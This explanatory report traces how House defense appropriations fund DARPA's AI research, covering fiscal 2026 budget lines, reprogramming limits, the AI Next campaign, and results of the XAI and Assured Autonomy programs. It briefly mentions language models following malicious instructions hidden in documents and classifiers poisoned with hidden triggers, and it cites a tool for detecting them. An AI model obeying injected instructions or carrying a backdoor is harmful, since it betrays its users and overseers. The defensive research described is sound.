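# House defense appropriations and DARPA's artificial intelligence programs

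## How a defense spending bill pays for DARPA's research

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US Department of Defense's agency for high-risk research. Its funding helped produce the internet, stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. It also funds work on artificial intelligence (AI), including learning systems whose decisions people can follow, evidence that autonomous machines behave safely, and programs that find and repair flaws in other software. Congress pays for this research mainly through the annual defense appropriations act. In the House of Representatives, the Appropriations Committee's Defense Subcommittee questions officials, drafts the House version of the bill and prepares the written instructions that go with it. Representative Ken Calvert chaired the subcommittee when it wrote the bill for fiscal 2026, the budget year that ran from October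 2025 through September 2026.

DARPA runs no laboratories. It pays others to do research, and its program managers largely decide who they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a background paper for members of Congress, reports that the agency had a little over 200 government employees, 100 of them program managers. The managers come from universities, companies and start-ups and usually stay three to five years, and about a quarter leave each year. A manager invents a program, sets its milestones, picks the teams and can stop the work if it fails. The head of the manager's office and DARPA's director must agree, but no outside panel has to. Managers at the National Science Foundation, by contrast, mostly inherit their programs and must use peer review. In fiscal 2020 companies did 62 percent of DARPA's research by value and universities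 18 percent.

When Congress funds DARPA, it is mostly paying for the judgment of about a hundred people on short appointments, and only in small part for particular projects. The budget's structure gives these people considerable discretion over how to spend the money.

### From request to contract

The yearly cycle starts with the president's budget request, which the law requires by the first Monday in February. The Defense Department lists its research requests in a table called the R-1. Each numbered row is a budget line (formally a "program element") and may cover many research programs.

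The fiscal 2026 bill departed far from the usual calendar. The administration released its request in pieces between May 2 and June 26, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). By the time the last piece arrived, the subcommittee had held six oversight hearings and seven classified sessions, and the full Appropriations Committee had already approved the bill, 36 to 27, on June 12. A committee report accompanies a bill and contains its funding tables and instructions. In the report for this bill, the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025), members complained that they had worked without a full proposal or detailed justification. Without a complete request, the committee compared its figures with the previous year's instead.

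The House passed the bill on July 18 by 221 votes to 209. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its own version on July 31, but the full Senate never took it up. The House bill provided $147.7 billion for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E), the part of the defense budget that contains DARPA, and the Senate committee's version provided $140.5 billion. Negotiators settled on $145.9 billion, but not before the new fiscal year began on October 1 and funding lapsed. A stopgap law provided funding from November 12 to January 30. Funding then lapsed again for a few days, and the final act became law on February 3, 2026, after a House vote of 217 to 214.

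These delays affect DARPA's new programs more than its existing work. The stopgap law prohibited the department from spending fiscal 2026 money on new research programs, and DARPA always has some waiting to start because it tests most ideas for three to five years and then moves on. Research money stays available for two years, so the department could draw on earlier balances for existing work while funding lapsed.

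A joint explanatory statement accompanies the final act, setting out what the House and Senate agreed and including the final tables. The fiscal 2026 statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*, gives instructions in the earlier House and Senate reports the same weight as its own text, except where it contradicts them. An instruction the House committee published in June 2025 could therefore still bind the department, by custom, in February 2026.

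The White House's Office of Management and Budget (2026) then apportions the money, releasing it to the department on a schedule; it approved the third version of that schedule on June 25, 2026. DARPA's offices publish calls for proposals, such as the *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), a "broad agency announcement" of August 28. Government reviewers judge the proposals on scientific grounds, and DARPA signs agreements with the winners. An agreement may be an ordinary contract or an "other transaction", a flexible agreement outside the normal procurement rules. Congress first allowed DARPA to use other transactions in 1989 so that it could reach companies unwilling to deal with those rules. DARPA's *MXO Office-wide Innovative Solutions Opening*, a call from an office that the agency launched in May 2026, offers several agreements of this type.

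By then, the next budget cycle was well under way. The Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name) published its fiscal 2027 request in *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) in April 2026, two months after the fiscal 2026 act became law.

### What the committee can order, and how firmly

Congress passes two big defense laws a year. The authorization act, which the armed services committees write, sets policy and recommends amounts, but the appropriations act provides the money. For example, authorization acts gave DARPA its permanent power to hire outside experts quickly, but not the funds to pay them.

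For example, both laws addressed a satellite-surveillance program. The fiscal 2026 authorization act ordered the Air Force to study whether a trial program for buying commercial imagery should become permanent. Without waiting for the study, the appropriators put $50 million into agreements with commercial providers and directed the Air Force to set up a lasting program.

The committee's instructions vary widely in force. A ban in the text of the act is the strongest, because only another law can lift it. Bans can also protect a program. The fiscal 2026 act, for example, forbids using funds to pause, cancel or terminate the E-7, a radar aircraft.

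The act appropriates a single sum for the account that contains DARPA, $35.2 billion in fiscal 2026, and a funding table in the joint explanatory statement divides it into lines. Rules on moving money hold the department to those lines, and a section of the act reinforces the rules by protecting the increases Congress has added. The words "only for" have a similar effect. When negotiators provided $500 million "only for" the makers of solid rocket motors, they created a "congressional special interest item", which the department must record at the stated amount and may not reduce without the committees' prior approval.

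A required report makes officials explain themselves without changing their funding. The fiscal 2026 statement gives the department 60 days to produce a spending plan for biological manufacturing, with details "below the project level", which is more detailed than anything in the funding table. Encouragement is the weakest tool. The same negotiators encouraged the Air Force to favor trapped ions, one approach to quantum computing, but attached no amount or deadline. An agency can legally ignore such encouragement, but it will have to ask the same subcommittee for money the following year.

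### A ban in practice: Total Information Awareness

Congress has used the strongest of these tools on DARPA. In 2002 the agency opened an Information Awareness Office, whose main program, Total Information Awareness, aimed to find foreign terrorists by searching very large collections of data for suspicious patterns. Members of Congress and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the data would include details of Americans' private lives.

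In 2003, Congress limited the use of funds for the program in Section 111 of a spending law for that fiscal year. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also added a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that the program should not develop tools for use against people in the United States without proper consultation and clear protection for civil liberties. DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness in May. The defense appropriations act for fiscal 2004 became law that September, and its Section 8131 barred the use of money from that act "or any other Act" for the program under its new name.

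Section 8131 exempted from this ban some tools for analyzing foreign intelligence on terrorism. Congress described these tools in a classified annex and paid for them through the intelligence budget. Congress ended DARPA's program completely, but one part of it, joint analysis software called Genoa II, moved to another research agency under the name Topsail.

### DARPA's budget lines in fiscal 2026

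Congress made less drastic, more typical changes to DARPA's budget in fiscal 2026. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) lists eight research lines under DARPA. The table shows the requested and final amounts for each, in millions of dollars.

| Budget line | Request | Final table | What Congress changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Opportunities | 360.456 | 349.077 | Undistributed reduction, 11.379 |
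| Access and Awareness | 100.791 | 99.415 | Undistributed reduction, 1.376 |
| Warfighting Performance | 278.121 | 311.316 | Added 35.000 for two rare-earth projects; cut 1.805 for insufficient justification |
| Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics | 1,347.049 | 1,333.786 | Undistributed reduction, 13.263 |
| Effects | 20.275 | 13.890 | Undistributed reduction, 6.385 |
| DARPA Advanced Technology Development | 1,643.465 | 1,545.920 | Undistributed reduction, 97.545 |
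| Advanced Complex Systems | 350.695 | 266.533 | Added 5.000 for intercepting cruise missiles; undistributed reduction, 89.162 |
| Advanced Enabling Technologies | 335.647 | 321.162 | Cut 14.485 for projected underexecution |
| All eight research lines | 4,436.499 | 4,241.099 | Net reduction, 195.400 |

Two further budget lines, totaling $129.3 million, pay for DARPA's staff and support, and Congress did not change them. They bring the agency's total in the final table to about $4.37 billion, which is $195 million less than the request but 5 percent more than the $4.15 billion of fiscal 2025.

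An "undistributed reduction" is a cut to a budget line's total that doesn't specify which projects lose money. The largest fell on DARPA Advanced Technology Development, which lost 5.9 percent of its request. DARPA could have spread that loss evenly, taking about $26 million from a $445 million project. It could also have delayed a new program, or cancelled one and spared the rest. Negotiators were more specific about a $400 million undistributed reduction to the department's testing research, where they explained their complaint and aimed the cut at the program's planned increases. Their notes on the account give no such explanation or direction for DARPA's cut.

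The last column of the table shows that Congress specified a purpose for each of the three additions, which total $40 million. It named no projects for the $235 million in reductions and left DARPA to decide how to absorb them, even for the two reductions that came with a reason ("insufficient justification" and "projected underexecution", an expectation that DARPA would not spend the money in time).

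Section 8151, a general provision in the act, cut many research lines slightly below the amounts in the final table, in connection with the government's small-business research programs. The Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026), the official starting point for later changes, shows a further cut of $17.82 million to DARPA Advanced Technology Development, leaving it with $1,528.1 million.

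Some of DARPA's money came from outside the annual bill. A July 2025 law, which Congress passed through a budget procedure called reconciliation, gave the department $152.3 billion to use through fiscal 2029. The House committee noted that this spending lay outside its jurisdiction. In June 2025 the department had planned to direct $350 million of it to DARPA, including $90 million for DARPA Advanced Technology Development. According to the joint explanatory statement, the first installment gave DARPA $300 million, with none for Advanced Technology Development.

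### Whether anyone can trace the AI money

All eight research lines were new in fiscal 2026. They replaced 13 older lines, which had more descriptive names, such as Sensor Technology and Electronics Technology. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, an entry in a commercial database of budget documents, describes the Emerging Opportunities line as a merger of DARPA's earlier basic research. Much of the old Network-Centric Warfare line went into DARPA Advanced Technology Development, according to Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026).

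DARPA's AI research was spread across several budget lines before the change and still is. The old Tactical Technology line paid for work on language understanding and on detecting faked media, and HigherGov's *Tactical Technology* shows its efforts moving to Access and Awareness. The Advanced Enabling Technologies line covers AI and machine learning along with electronics, quantum science, photonics, materials, communications and cyber technology, according to HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies*. The old Information and Communications Technology line, which funded computing systems, fell from $364.8 million in fiscal 2025 to zero in the 2026 request.

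The table that Congress approves doesn't show how much DARPA spends on AI. The Army has three research lines with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles, and it requested $41.2 million for them for fiscal 2026, but DARPA has no such line. To get a figure for DARPA, a reader has to decide which of the programs described in the agency's justification book count as AI and add up their funding. Comparing fiscal 2025 with 2026 also requires following each program from its old line to its new one.

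DARPA Advanced Technology Development includes a project of the same name that accounts for $974 million, about a fifth of the agency's research request. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* describes this project as containing classified programs without public details. Any public total for DARPA's AI work is therefore either incomplete or supplied by DARPA. For example, the agency announced more than $2 billion for its AI Next campaign in 2018, a figure that matches no row in any funding table.

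### Moving money after the act has passed

The department may shift funds between lines during the year, which budget officials call reprogramming. For research, the committees must approve in advance only once the moves into or out of a line exceed $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever is less. The 20 percent limit therefore matters only for lines smaller than $75 million.

Effects was the only one of DARPA's eight research lines with a limit below $15 million on moving money out without approval. It stood at $13.73 million after the Section 8151 cut, so its limit was about $2.7 million. The $15 million limit for the other seven was roughly 15 percent of Access and Awareness but just under 1 percent of DARPA Advanced Technology Development. The limit is cumulative, so if DARPA moved $9 million out of one of those seven lines in March and another $7 million in June, the second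 move would bring the total to $16 million and require approval.

DARPA may not undo a specific cut by Congress by moving small amounts of money without approval, so it could not move $10 million from another line into DARPA Advanced Technology Development to offset the cut there. It also may not divert money that Congress added for a specific purpose. The $5 million added for intercepting cruise missiles must be used for that purpose unless the committees agree otherwise.

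The $15 million rule applies to the total of an R-1 line, so, apart from special interest items, it does not restrict how DARPA divides a line among its programs. The joint explanatory statement defines "program, project, and activity" at a much finer level, but that definition is for a 1985 deficit-control law and its automatic cuts, not for reprogramming. A manager can end a disappointing project and, with the director's agreement, have its money moved to a better one. Within the $321 million for Advanced Enabling Technologies, DARPA could double its spending on machine learning at the expense of photonics, or do the reverse, without reaching the threshold for committee approval.

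## The AI Next campaign and what House appropriators said about DARPA's AI work

DARPA can divide its budget lines among programs largely as it likes, so it can assemble a large research campaign without asking Congress for a separate line. Its director, Steven Walker, presented one such campaign, AI Next, on September 7, 2018, at a symposium for the agency's 60th anniversary. DARPA (2018) described it as a multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programs.

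### The three waves

DARPA justified the campaign with a short history of AI in three waves. In the first, which began in the 1960s, experts wrote down their knowledge as rules and a computer applied them. Tax preparation software still works this way. These systems do well on narrow tasks, but writing the rules is slow and costly, and the systems fail in situations the experts didn't anticipate.

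The second wave, from the 1990s, was machine learning. A program finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data and applies them to new cases, instead of following handwritten rules. DARPA said these systems needed a lot of good training data, did not adapt to changing conditions, came with few guarantees about performance and could not explain their results.

DARPA wanted AI Next to bring about a third wave of machines that understand their situation and reason about it. In a presentation that October, Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, summed up the three waves with the verbs "describe" for handcrafted rules, "recognize" for machine learning, and "explain" for the emerging third wave (Highnam, 2018). One slide illustrates "explain" with a system that identifies a Russian tank and gives the shape of its front fender as the reason.

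DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, a longer summary of the program, also makes a military argument. Forces had learned to operate machines remotely over networks, but an enemy can jam the signal, and it arrives late over long distances. A machine that has lost contact with its operator must make its own decisions, and DARPA judged that existing systems were not nearly intelligent enough for that.

### What the campaign contained

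DARPA organized the work into five areas.

| Area | Problem DARPA identified | Work planned or under way |
|---|---|---|
| New Capabilities | Slow department processes, such as approving software for use | Automating software approval and security-clearance checks; applying AI to prosthetic limbs, faked images and cyberattacks |
| Robust AI | Researchers poorly understood how AI systems fail | Theory and experiments on failure, so that troops could rely on the systems |
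| Adversarial AI | Attackers could fool a model with changes that would never fool a person, or corrupt its training data | Protection for systems in wide military use |
| High Performance AI | Machine learning used too much electricity, computing power and labeled data | Specialized chips, analog processing and methods that need fewer labels |
| Next Generation AI | Systems lacked common sense and could not explain their actions | New algorithms with both abilities |

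This portfolio included XAI, on explainable AI, and Assured Autonomy, on evidence for the safety of learning systems. Highnam's slides also list machines that keep learning while in use, large-scale searches for intruders on computer networks, and chips modeled on the brain. Common-sense research had three parts: working out what motivates people, predicting how everyday objects behave, and storing and using general knowledge.

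Some of the goals were specific enough to check. DARPA hoped to vet a person for a security clearance in a week and approve a software system in a day. Highnam added the goals of designing chips ten times faster with fewer people and bridging a break in the spinal cord. DARPA now lists AI Next as complete, but its two summaries of the campaign do not mention the one-week and one-day targets or whether they were met. The longer summary reports that analog processing of AI algorithms achieved a thousandfold gain in both speed and power efficiency over the best digital processors. DARPA did not name the algorithms or the processors, so the figure is a poor guide to the hardware's general performance.

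### AI Exploration

DARPA called its Artificial Intelligence Exploration program, announced in July 2018, a key component of the campaign. AI Exploration paid for small, risky studies on a fast schedule. DARPA would publish a call on a particular topic and aim to have projects running within three months. Researchers had 18 months from the award to establish whether the idea was feasible, whereas a typical DARPA program takes three to five years.

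Highnam described the money as a "funding pool" for proof-of-concept studies, which were meant to measure an idea's risks before DARPA committed to a full program. A negative result could be useful because it might spare the agency a much larger failure. Because the topics were chosen outside the annual budget cycle, appropriators working many months ahead could not know which studies the pool would support. DARPA renewed the program in August 2019 and later issued calls under another announcement.

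### How much of the $2 billion was new

The announcement combined new and existing programs without giving separate amounts for each, and it gave no start or end year for the spending. DARPA's *AI Next*, the shorter of the two summaries, omits the same details. Neither summary reports what the agency eventually spent.

The number of programs is also uncertain. In September 2018 DARPA had more than 20 programs trying to advance AI and more than 60 others applying it in some way. The longer summary places those 60 within the campaign's New Capabilities area, which would make more than 80 programs in all, but the shorter one gives the total as "some 50 new and existing programs".

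At the same time, DARPA was promoting the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, a $1.5 billion program of microelectronics research. Highnam presented it and AI Next as separate achievements, but DARPA's longer summary gives the chip initiative as an example of the work under New Capabilities. Adding the two headline figures together may therefore count some of the money twice.

The $2 billion campaign was large for DARPA under any plausible schedule. The agency requested $3.4 billion for fiscal 2019. Spread evenly over five years, the campaign would come to $400 million a year, or about 12 percent of that request; over three years, it would be nearly 20 percent. But because some of the programs already existed, the announcement does not show that DARPA's total budget or its AI spending grew by $2 billion. Growth in AI spending is also hard to measure in recent years, because DARPA still has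 no budget line for AI.

### Large language models and the third wave

Within a few years, large language models tested DARPA's forecast. These neural networks learn from enormous collections of text, mainly by predicting what comes next. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. Later models could hold long conversations, write software and work through difficult problems in many fields.

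This was much of what Walker had asked for. He wanted machines with "human-like communication and reasoning capabilities" that could recognize new situations and adapt to them. He had argued that machine learning in its existing form could not produce such machines, because its training would have to cover every eventuality, which was impossible. Language model developers nonetheless made much progress toward that goal by scaling up statistical learning, the approach he doubted. Training on enough varied text produced systems that could handle many requests nobody had anticipated.

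DARPA said that it was pushing beyond the techniques of machine learning, and its account of the three waves did badly as a forecast about techniques. The account could be defended on the grounds that DARPA defined the third wave by what machines can do, so a model that adapts to context belongs to it. That is a fair reading of "contextual adaptation", but it doesn't rescue the forecast about techniques.

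DARPA's list of weaknesses has held up better, at least in part. Language models need even more data than earlier systems did, but most of their training requires no human labels because the text itself supplies the right answer at each step. Labeling was one of the costs DARPA had considered prohibitive. The complaint that learning systems do not adapt is largely out of date. The other two complaints still hold. Developers cannot guarantee how a large model will behave in every situation. A model can readily write out reasons for an answer, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced it.

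The campaign's work on robustness and on attacks did not depend on the forecast being right. A language model that follows a malicious instruction hidden in a document has the kind of vulnerability DARPA grouped under Adversarial AI, even though the attack is very different from altering a photograph. Funding dozens of programs partly protected DARPA against being wrong about where the field was going.

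DARPA put more weight on these remaining weaknesses in its next initiative, AI Forward, which it launched in 2023. That summer it held workshops with researchers from universities, companies and government on AI that people can trust with national security tasks. The discussions covered the theory of AI, the engineering of reliable systems and how people and machines work together.

### The House report for fiscal 2026

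The House committee's report on the fiscal 2026 bill gave DARPA no direction on any of this in its text on defense-wide research, the account that contains the agency. That part of the House Appropriations Committee's report has five items with their own headings:

- $10 million to monitor weapons for cyberattacks while they are in use
- encouragement to help NASA with upgrades at its Armstrong Test Facility
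- support for the office that investigates unidentified anomalous phenomena, popularly known as UFOs
- encouragement to work with research institutions on a new way of reimbursing their overhead costs
- encouragement to study indoor air quality

None of the five items is about DARPA's AI work. The one on overhead comes closest to affecting it, since DARPA pays universities to do some of its research, but the committee addressed that item to the whole department.

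The committee did discuss AI in the Army's section, where it encouraged officials to review the use of machine learning in soldiers' vision equipment. This would spare soldiers from adjusting the settings by hand during combat. The committee attached no money or deadline to the request.

The lack of a full budget request can explain at most part of the committee's silence on DARPA, because the committee still gave detailed instructions on other programs. For example, it required quarterly briefings on the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. It also noted that the Air Force had previously requested money for the drone in the same budget line as a new fighter, which made the spending hard for Congress to follow. The fiscal 2025 funding tables had therefore given the drone its own line, and for fiscal 2026 the committee recommended $494.9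 million for it.

Appropriators could likewise create a separate budget line for DARPA's AI research, which is also mixed with other work. This would let them see the total and set it themselves, but DARPA would lose some of its freedom to move money between projects. The committee did not explain in its report why it left the arrangement alone. It may have trusted DARPA's judgment or had other priorities. Any instructions about classified projects would be in a classified annex.

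The headed items on defense-wide research in the final agreement do not mention DARPA's AI work either. The Senate Appropriations Committee's joint explanatory statement has four such items after its table for that research, on aerospace composites, biological manufacturing, a microelectronics agency and the budget of the department's testing center. The agreement kept the House's $10 million for monitoring weapons as an addition to a cybersecurity line.

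Negotiators added money for AI in other parts of the account. They provided $10 million for energy-efficient AI training and computing at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Another $5.7 million went to "AI-ready data" in a line named Alpha-1 Development Activities, and $5 million went to an AI kit for detecting threats through cellular signals, in a program to counter weapons of mass destruction. DARPA received no addition labeled as AI; the closest was the $5 million for intercepting cruise missiles autonomously.

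These additions are small, but they show that appropriators were willing to single out particular AI products for other offices, which they did not do at DARPA.

### The fiscal 2027 bill

The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), a summary from June 10, 2026, includes $5.1 billion for DARPA in fiscal 2027, about 17 percent more than the agency's fiscal 2026 total. The department's total research budget would grow by about half, to $221 billion, so DARPA's share of it would fall from 3.0 percent to 2.3 percent.

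The same summary lists six areas of technology for "maximum support", beginning with applied artificial intelligence. It describes them as department priorities and does not assign any part of DARPA's $5.1 billion to AI. The bill would also give $1 billion to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $1.1 billion to the Defense Innovation Unit. Calvert, the subcommittee's chairman, singled out the Defense Innovation Unit as a priority when the full committee approved the bill 34 to 27 on June 24. The House Appropriations Committee's announcement of that vote, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026), does not mention DARPA.

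The parties disagreed somewhat over AI. The Republican majority announced that it had defeated a Democratic proposal that would have "stifled AI innovation", but did not describe what the proposal would have done. House Appropriations Committee Democrats objected that the bill would let Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut $1 billion from across the department on the assumption that AI tools would save that much. That dispute was about the department's use of AI to reduce its own costs, and the Democrats' summary did not mention DARPA's research.

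Calvert reported the bill on June 26 as H.R. 9495, with House Report 119-715. The House placed it on the calendar of bills awaiting floor action the same day, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its own draft for a committee vote in mid-November.

The Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $1,072.7 billion in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, within about $500 million of the figure House Democrats gave for the House bill. Disputes over other issues stood in the way of a deal. Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, described negotiations over halting money for offensive action against Iran while paying to rebuild munitions stocks. Senate leaders wanted to combine government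 funding with several other bills, while House Republican leaders reportedly preferred to pass it alone.

As of December 7, 2026, Congress had not settled the matter, and existing funding was due to run out on December 11, a date Congress chose in a summer deal to avoid a shutdown before the election (Cohen 2026, *BGOV Budget*). The Senate's package would fund the government only into early 2027. If Congress extended current spending levels, DARPA's annual funding rate would be roughly $700 million below the House figure. Stopgap laws also commonly prohibit new research programs, as the one for fiscal 2026 did. H.R. 9495 will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January, and the next House would then have to introduce a new bill.

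## Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy: methods and results

Two programs in the AI Next campaign, Explainable AI (XAI) and Assured Autonomy, dealt with weaknesses of machine learning that large language models still have. DARPA had started both before it announced the campaign, so their share of the $2 billion was not new money.

XAI began in May 2017 on a four-year plan, and Clancey dates it from 2017 to 2021 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy that August, citing driverless vehicles and drones as examples. DARPA's February 2018 budget document *Information & Communications Technology* describes Assured Autonomy as "an outgrowth" of XAI.

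### What the programs cost

That document and the following year's edition, DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), give the early funding in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | XAI | Assured Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.1 | None |
| 2018 | 17.4 | 15.7 |
| 2019 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| 2020 (request) | 26.1 | 25.6 |

Even with the full 2020 request, the two programs come to about $132 million, which is small beside the AI Next total.

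Between the two editions, XAI's figure for fiscal 2018 fell by exactly $1 million and Assured Autonomy's rose by the same amount, which suggests that DARPA moved money from one to the other. Both programs were in the Information and Communications Technology budget line, so DARPA could make such a shift without asking Congress.

Congress added $25 million to that line for fiscal 2019, in the project that held both programs, under the title "DARPA Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence". DARPA listed the addition separately, and neither program's figure includes it. The agency budgeted $3.2 million less for XAI that year than it had requested.

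### Ways to explain a decision

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define an explainable system as one that can give a user its reasons, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. Eleven teams built such systems, which had to help analysts sort through images, video and text, or help operators direct autonomous machines. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

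DARPA expected the most accurate methods to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a graph they call "notional", which shows DARPA's assumption rather than measurements. The teams took three approaches to avoiding the trade-off.

"Deep explanation" changes a neural network so that it learns features people recognize, or trains a second network to explain the first one's answers in words. Raytheon BBN's team matched neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so its system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Using a second network is riskier because its explanations, like a language model's, may not match the computation that produced the answer.

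"Interpretable models" have a structure that people can follow from the start. In a decision tree, for example, a user can trace each branch to the conclusion. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas recognized human activities in cooking videos using a family of models that includes decision trees.

In "model induction," researchers change a system's inputs, observe its outputs, and fit a simpler model to the pattern, without altering the system itself. The simpler model is an approximation and can mislead where the original behaves in a complicated way. Charles River Analytics used a similar method on a network that detects pedestrians, adding and removing concepts and building a causal model of the effects.

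### A worked example: RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) also treated the classifier as a black box in *RISE*, but produced a heat map instead of a simpler model. They acknowledged partial funding from XAI. All three worked at Boston University, which had researchers on the program's Berkeley-led team.

RISE hides random parts of a picture, runs the classifier on what remains and records its confidence in a given answer. A pixel gets a high score if the classifier tends to be confident when that pixel is visible. The formula for the score of pixel λ is:

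S(λ) ≈ (1 / (p · N)) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ), summed over masks i = 1 to N

Here, I is the image and Mᵢ is a mask, with 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the image and mask pixel by pixel, f is the classifier's confidence, p is the chance that a pixel is visible, and N is the number of masks.

Suppose there are four masks and p is one half, so that p · N equals 2. The classifier's confidence that the picture shows a cow is 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 under the respective masks. A pixel visible only under the first two masks gets a score of (0.8 + 0.6) / 2, or 0.70, and one visible only under the last two masks gets 0.10. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, the score is the average prediction when the pixel is kept, if we ignore the partial shading at the edges of real masks.

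Hiding pixels independently would create far too many possible masks, and scattered changes can confuse a classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore drew each mask on a 7-by-7 grid, enlarged it smoothly to 224 by 224 pixels and shifted it at random. They used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50. ResNet50 detected a cow in one picture of several sheep. The heat map highlighted the one black sheep as the evidence for the cow, and the researchers suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

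To compare RISE with other methods, they blanked out pixels from the most to the least important and tracked how fast the classifier's confidence fell. A good map should produce a steep drop, and so a low "deletion" score. For "insertion" they started from a blurred image and restored the important pixels first, so a higher score is better. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs:

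| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME, which fits a simple model around one image | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal signals | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window, which covers one square at a time | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE scored best on both measures, but the comparison favored it somewhat. LIME ran with 1,000 samples against 8,000 for RISE, and the deletion test resembles the way RISE builds its maps. Petsiuk and colleagues also warned that blanking creates odd images, such as an oval patch on a plain background that might look like a balloon to a classifier. A different test checks whether the map's brightest point falls inside a box that people drew around the object. On one dataset, RISE scored 88.9 percent on this test with ResNet50, while an older method that needs access to the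 network's internals scored 90.6 percent.

A more basic fault of some heat-map methods is that their maps barely depend on what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation, for example, traces signals backward from the answer to the pixels. Its maps change little when random numbers replace the trained weights in the network's upper layers, because they mostly pick out edges. Grad-CAM doesn't have this fault, since its maps do change under the same treatment. RISE's formula also guards against it. If a network's confidence stayed the same whatever the mask hid, every pixel would get about the same score and the map would be nearly flat.

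RISE remains a standard reference. The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) presents it as usable with any vision model and describes its maps as smooth and free of noise. The maps are not always free of noise, since Petsiuk and colleagues published several noisy ones as failures. They also described the method as computationally heavy. Running the model thousands of times per picture was practical with ResNet50, but would take much more computation with the much larger models of 2026.

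### Whether explanations helped people

Petsiuk and colleagues kept people out of their main tests because a person's idea of the right evidence may differ from what the classifier used. That is sensible for checking whether a map is faithful, but XAI also aimed to make explanations useful. Gunning and Aha held that an explanation's value depends on how much it helps its users, and that measuring this requires experiments with people.

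The program's evaluation plan had users perform a task under four conditions:

- with the XAI system but no explanations
- with an explanation for every decision
- with partial explanations, to find out which features mattered
- with a leading conventional system that could not explain itself

Researchers used the last condition to check whether making a system explainable had made it less accurate. They measured how satisfied users were, how well users could predict the system's behavior and perform the task, and whether users knew when to trust the system.

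Turek, the program's later manager, reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that 12,700 people participated in its studies, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse.

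Turek listed these conclusions without saying how large the gains were. They still undermine satisfaction as a measure of success, because people can like an explanation that slows them down. Trust has the same problem as a measure. In driving studies at Berkeley, users gave a self-driving system advice as written rules, and their trust rose well beyond what explanations alone had achieved. Turek reported that the advice also improved safety. Without that improvement, the extra trust would have been a hazard.

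In a medical study, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explained an algorithm's finding of a collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar cases. The radiologists learned to predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. That understanding is useful to someone who has to judge when the algorithm will fail, but the result doesn't show that patients got better diagnoses.

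The strongest practical results came from using explanations to debug models. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers when a hidden trigger appears in the image. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors alone. Another method, Guided Zoom, compared the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier had relied on in training. This raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on pictures of aircraft.

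XAI was unusual in testing its methods on so many people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how explanations affect people working with machines, reports that very few earlier projects in the field had included human participants. It also argues for standard measures and experimental protocols, which suggests that researchers had not agreed on how to evaluate explanations a year after XAI ended, despite the program's framework.

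### How Assured Autonomy was meant to work

An explanation may help an operator notice a mistake, but the operator of a fast-moving vehicle may not have time to read one. Assured Autonomy therefore focused on the machine's behavior. DARPA (2020) described the difficulty as a lack of mathematics for guaranteeing that learned components work correctly. Ordinary certification also assumes that a system stops changing once it enters service.

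DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* calls the program's approach "continual assurance". Engineers make a provisional safety case before the system goes into use, then keep checking and updating that case during operation. This requires both verification and monitoring.

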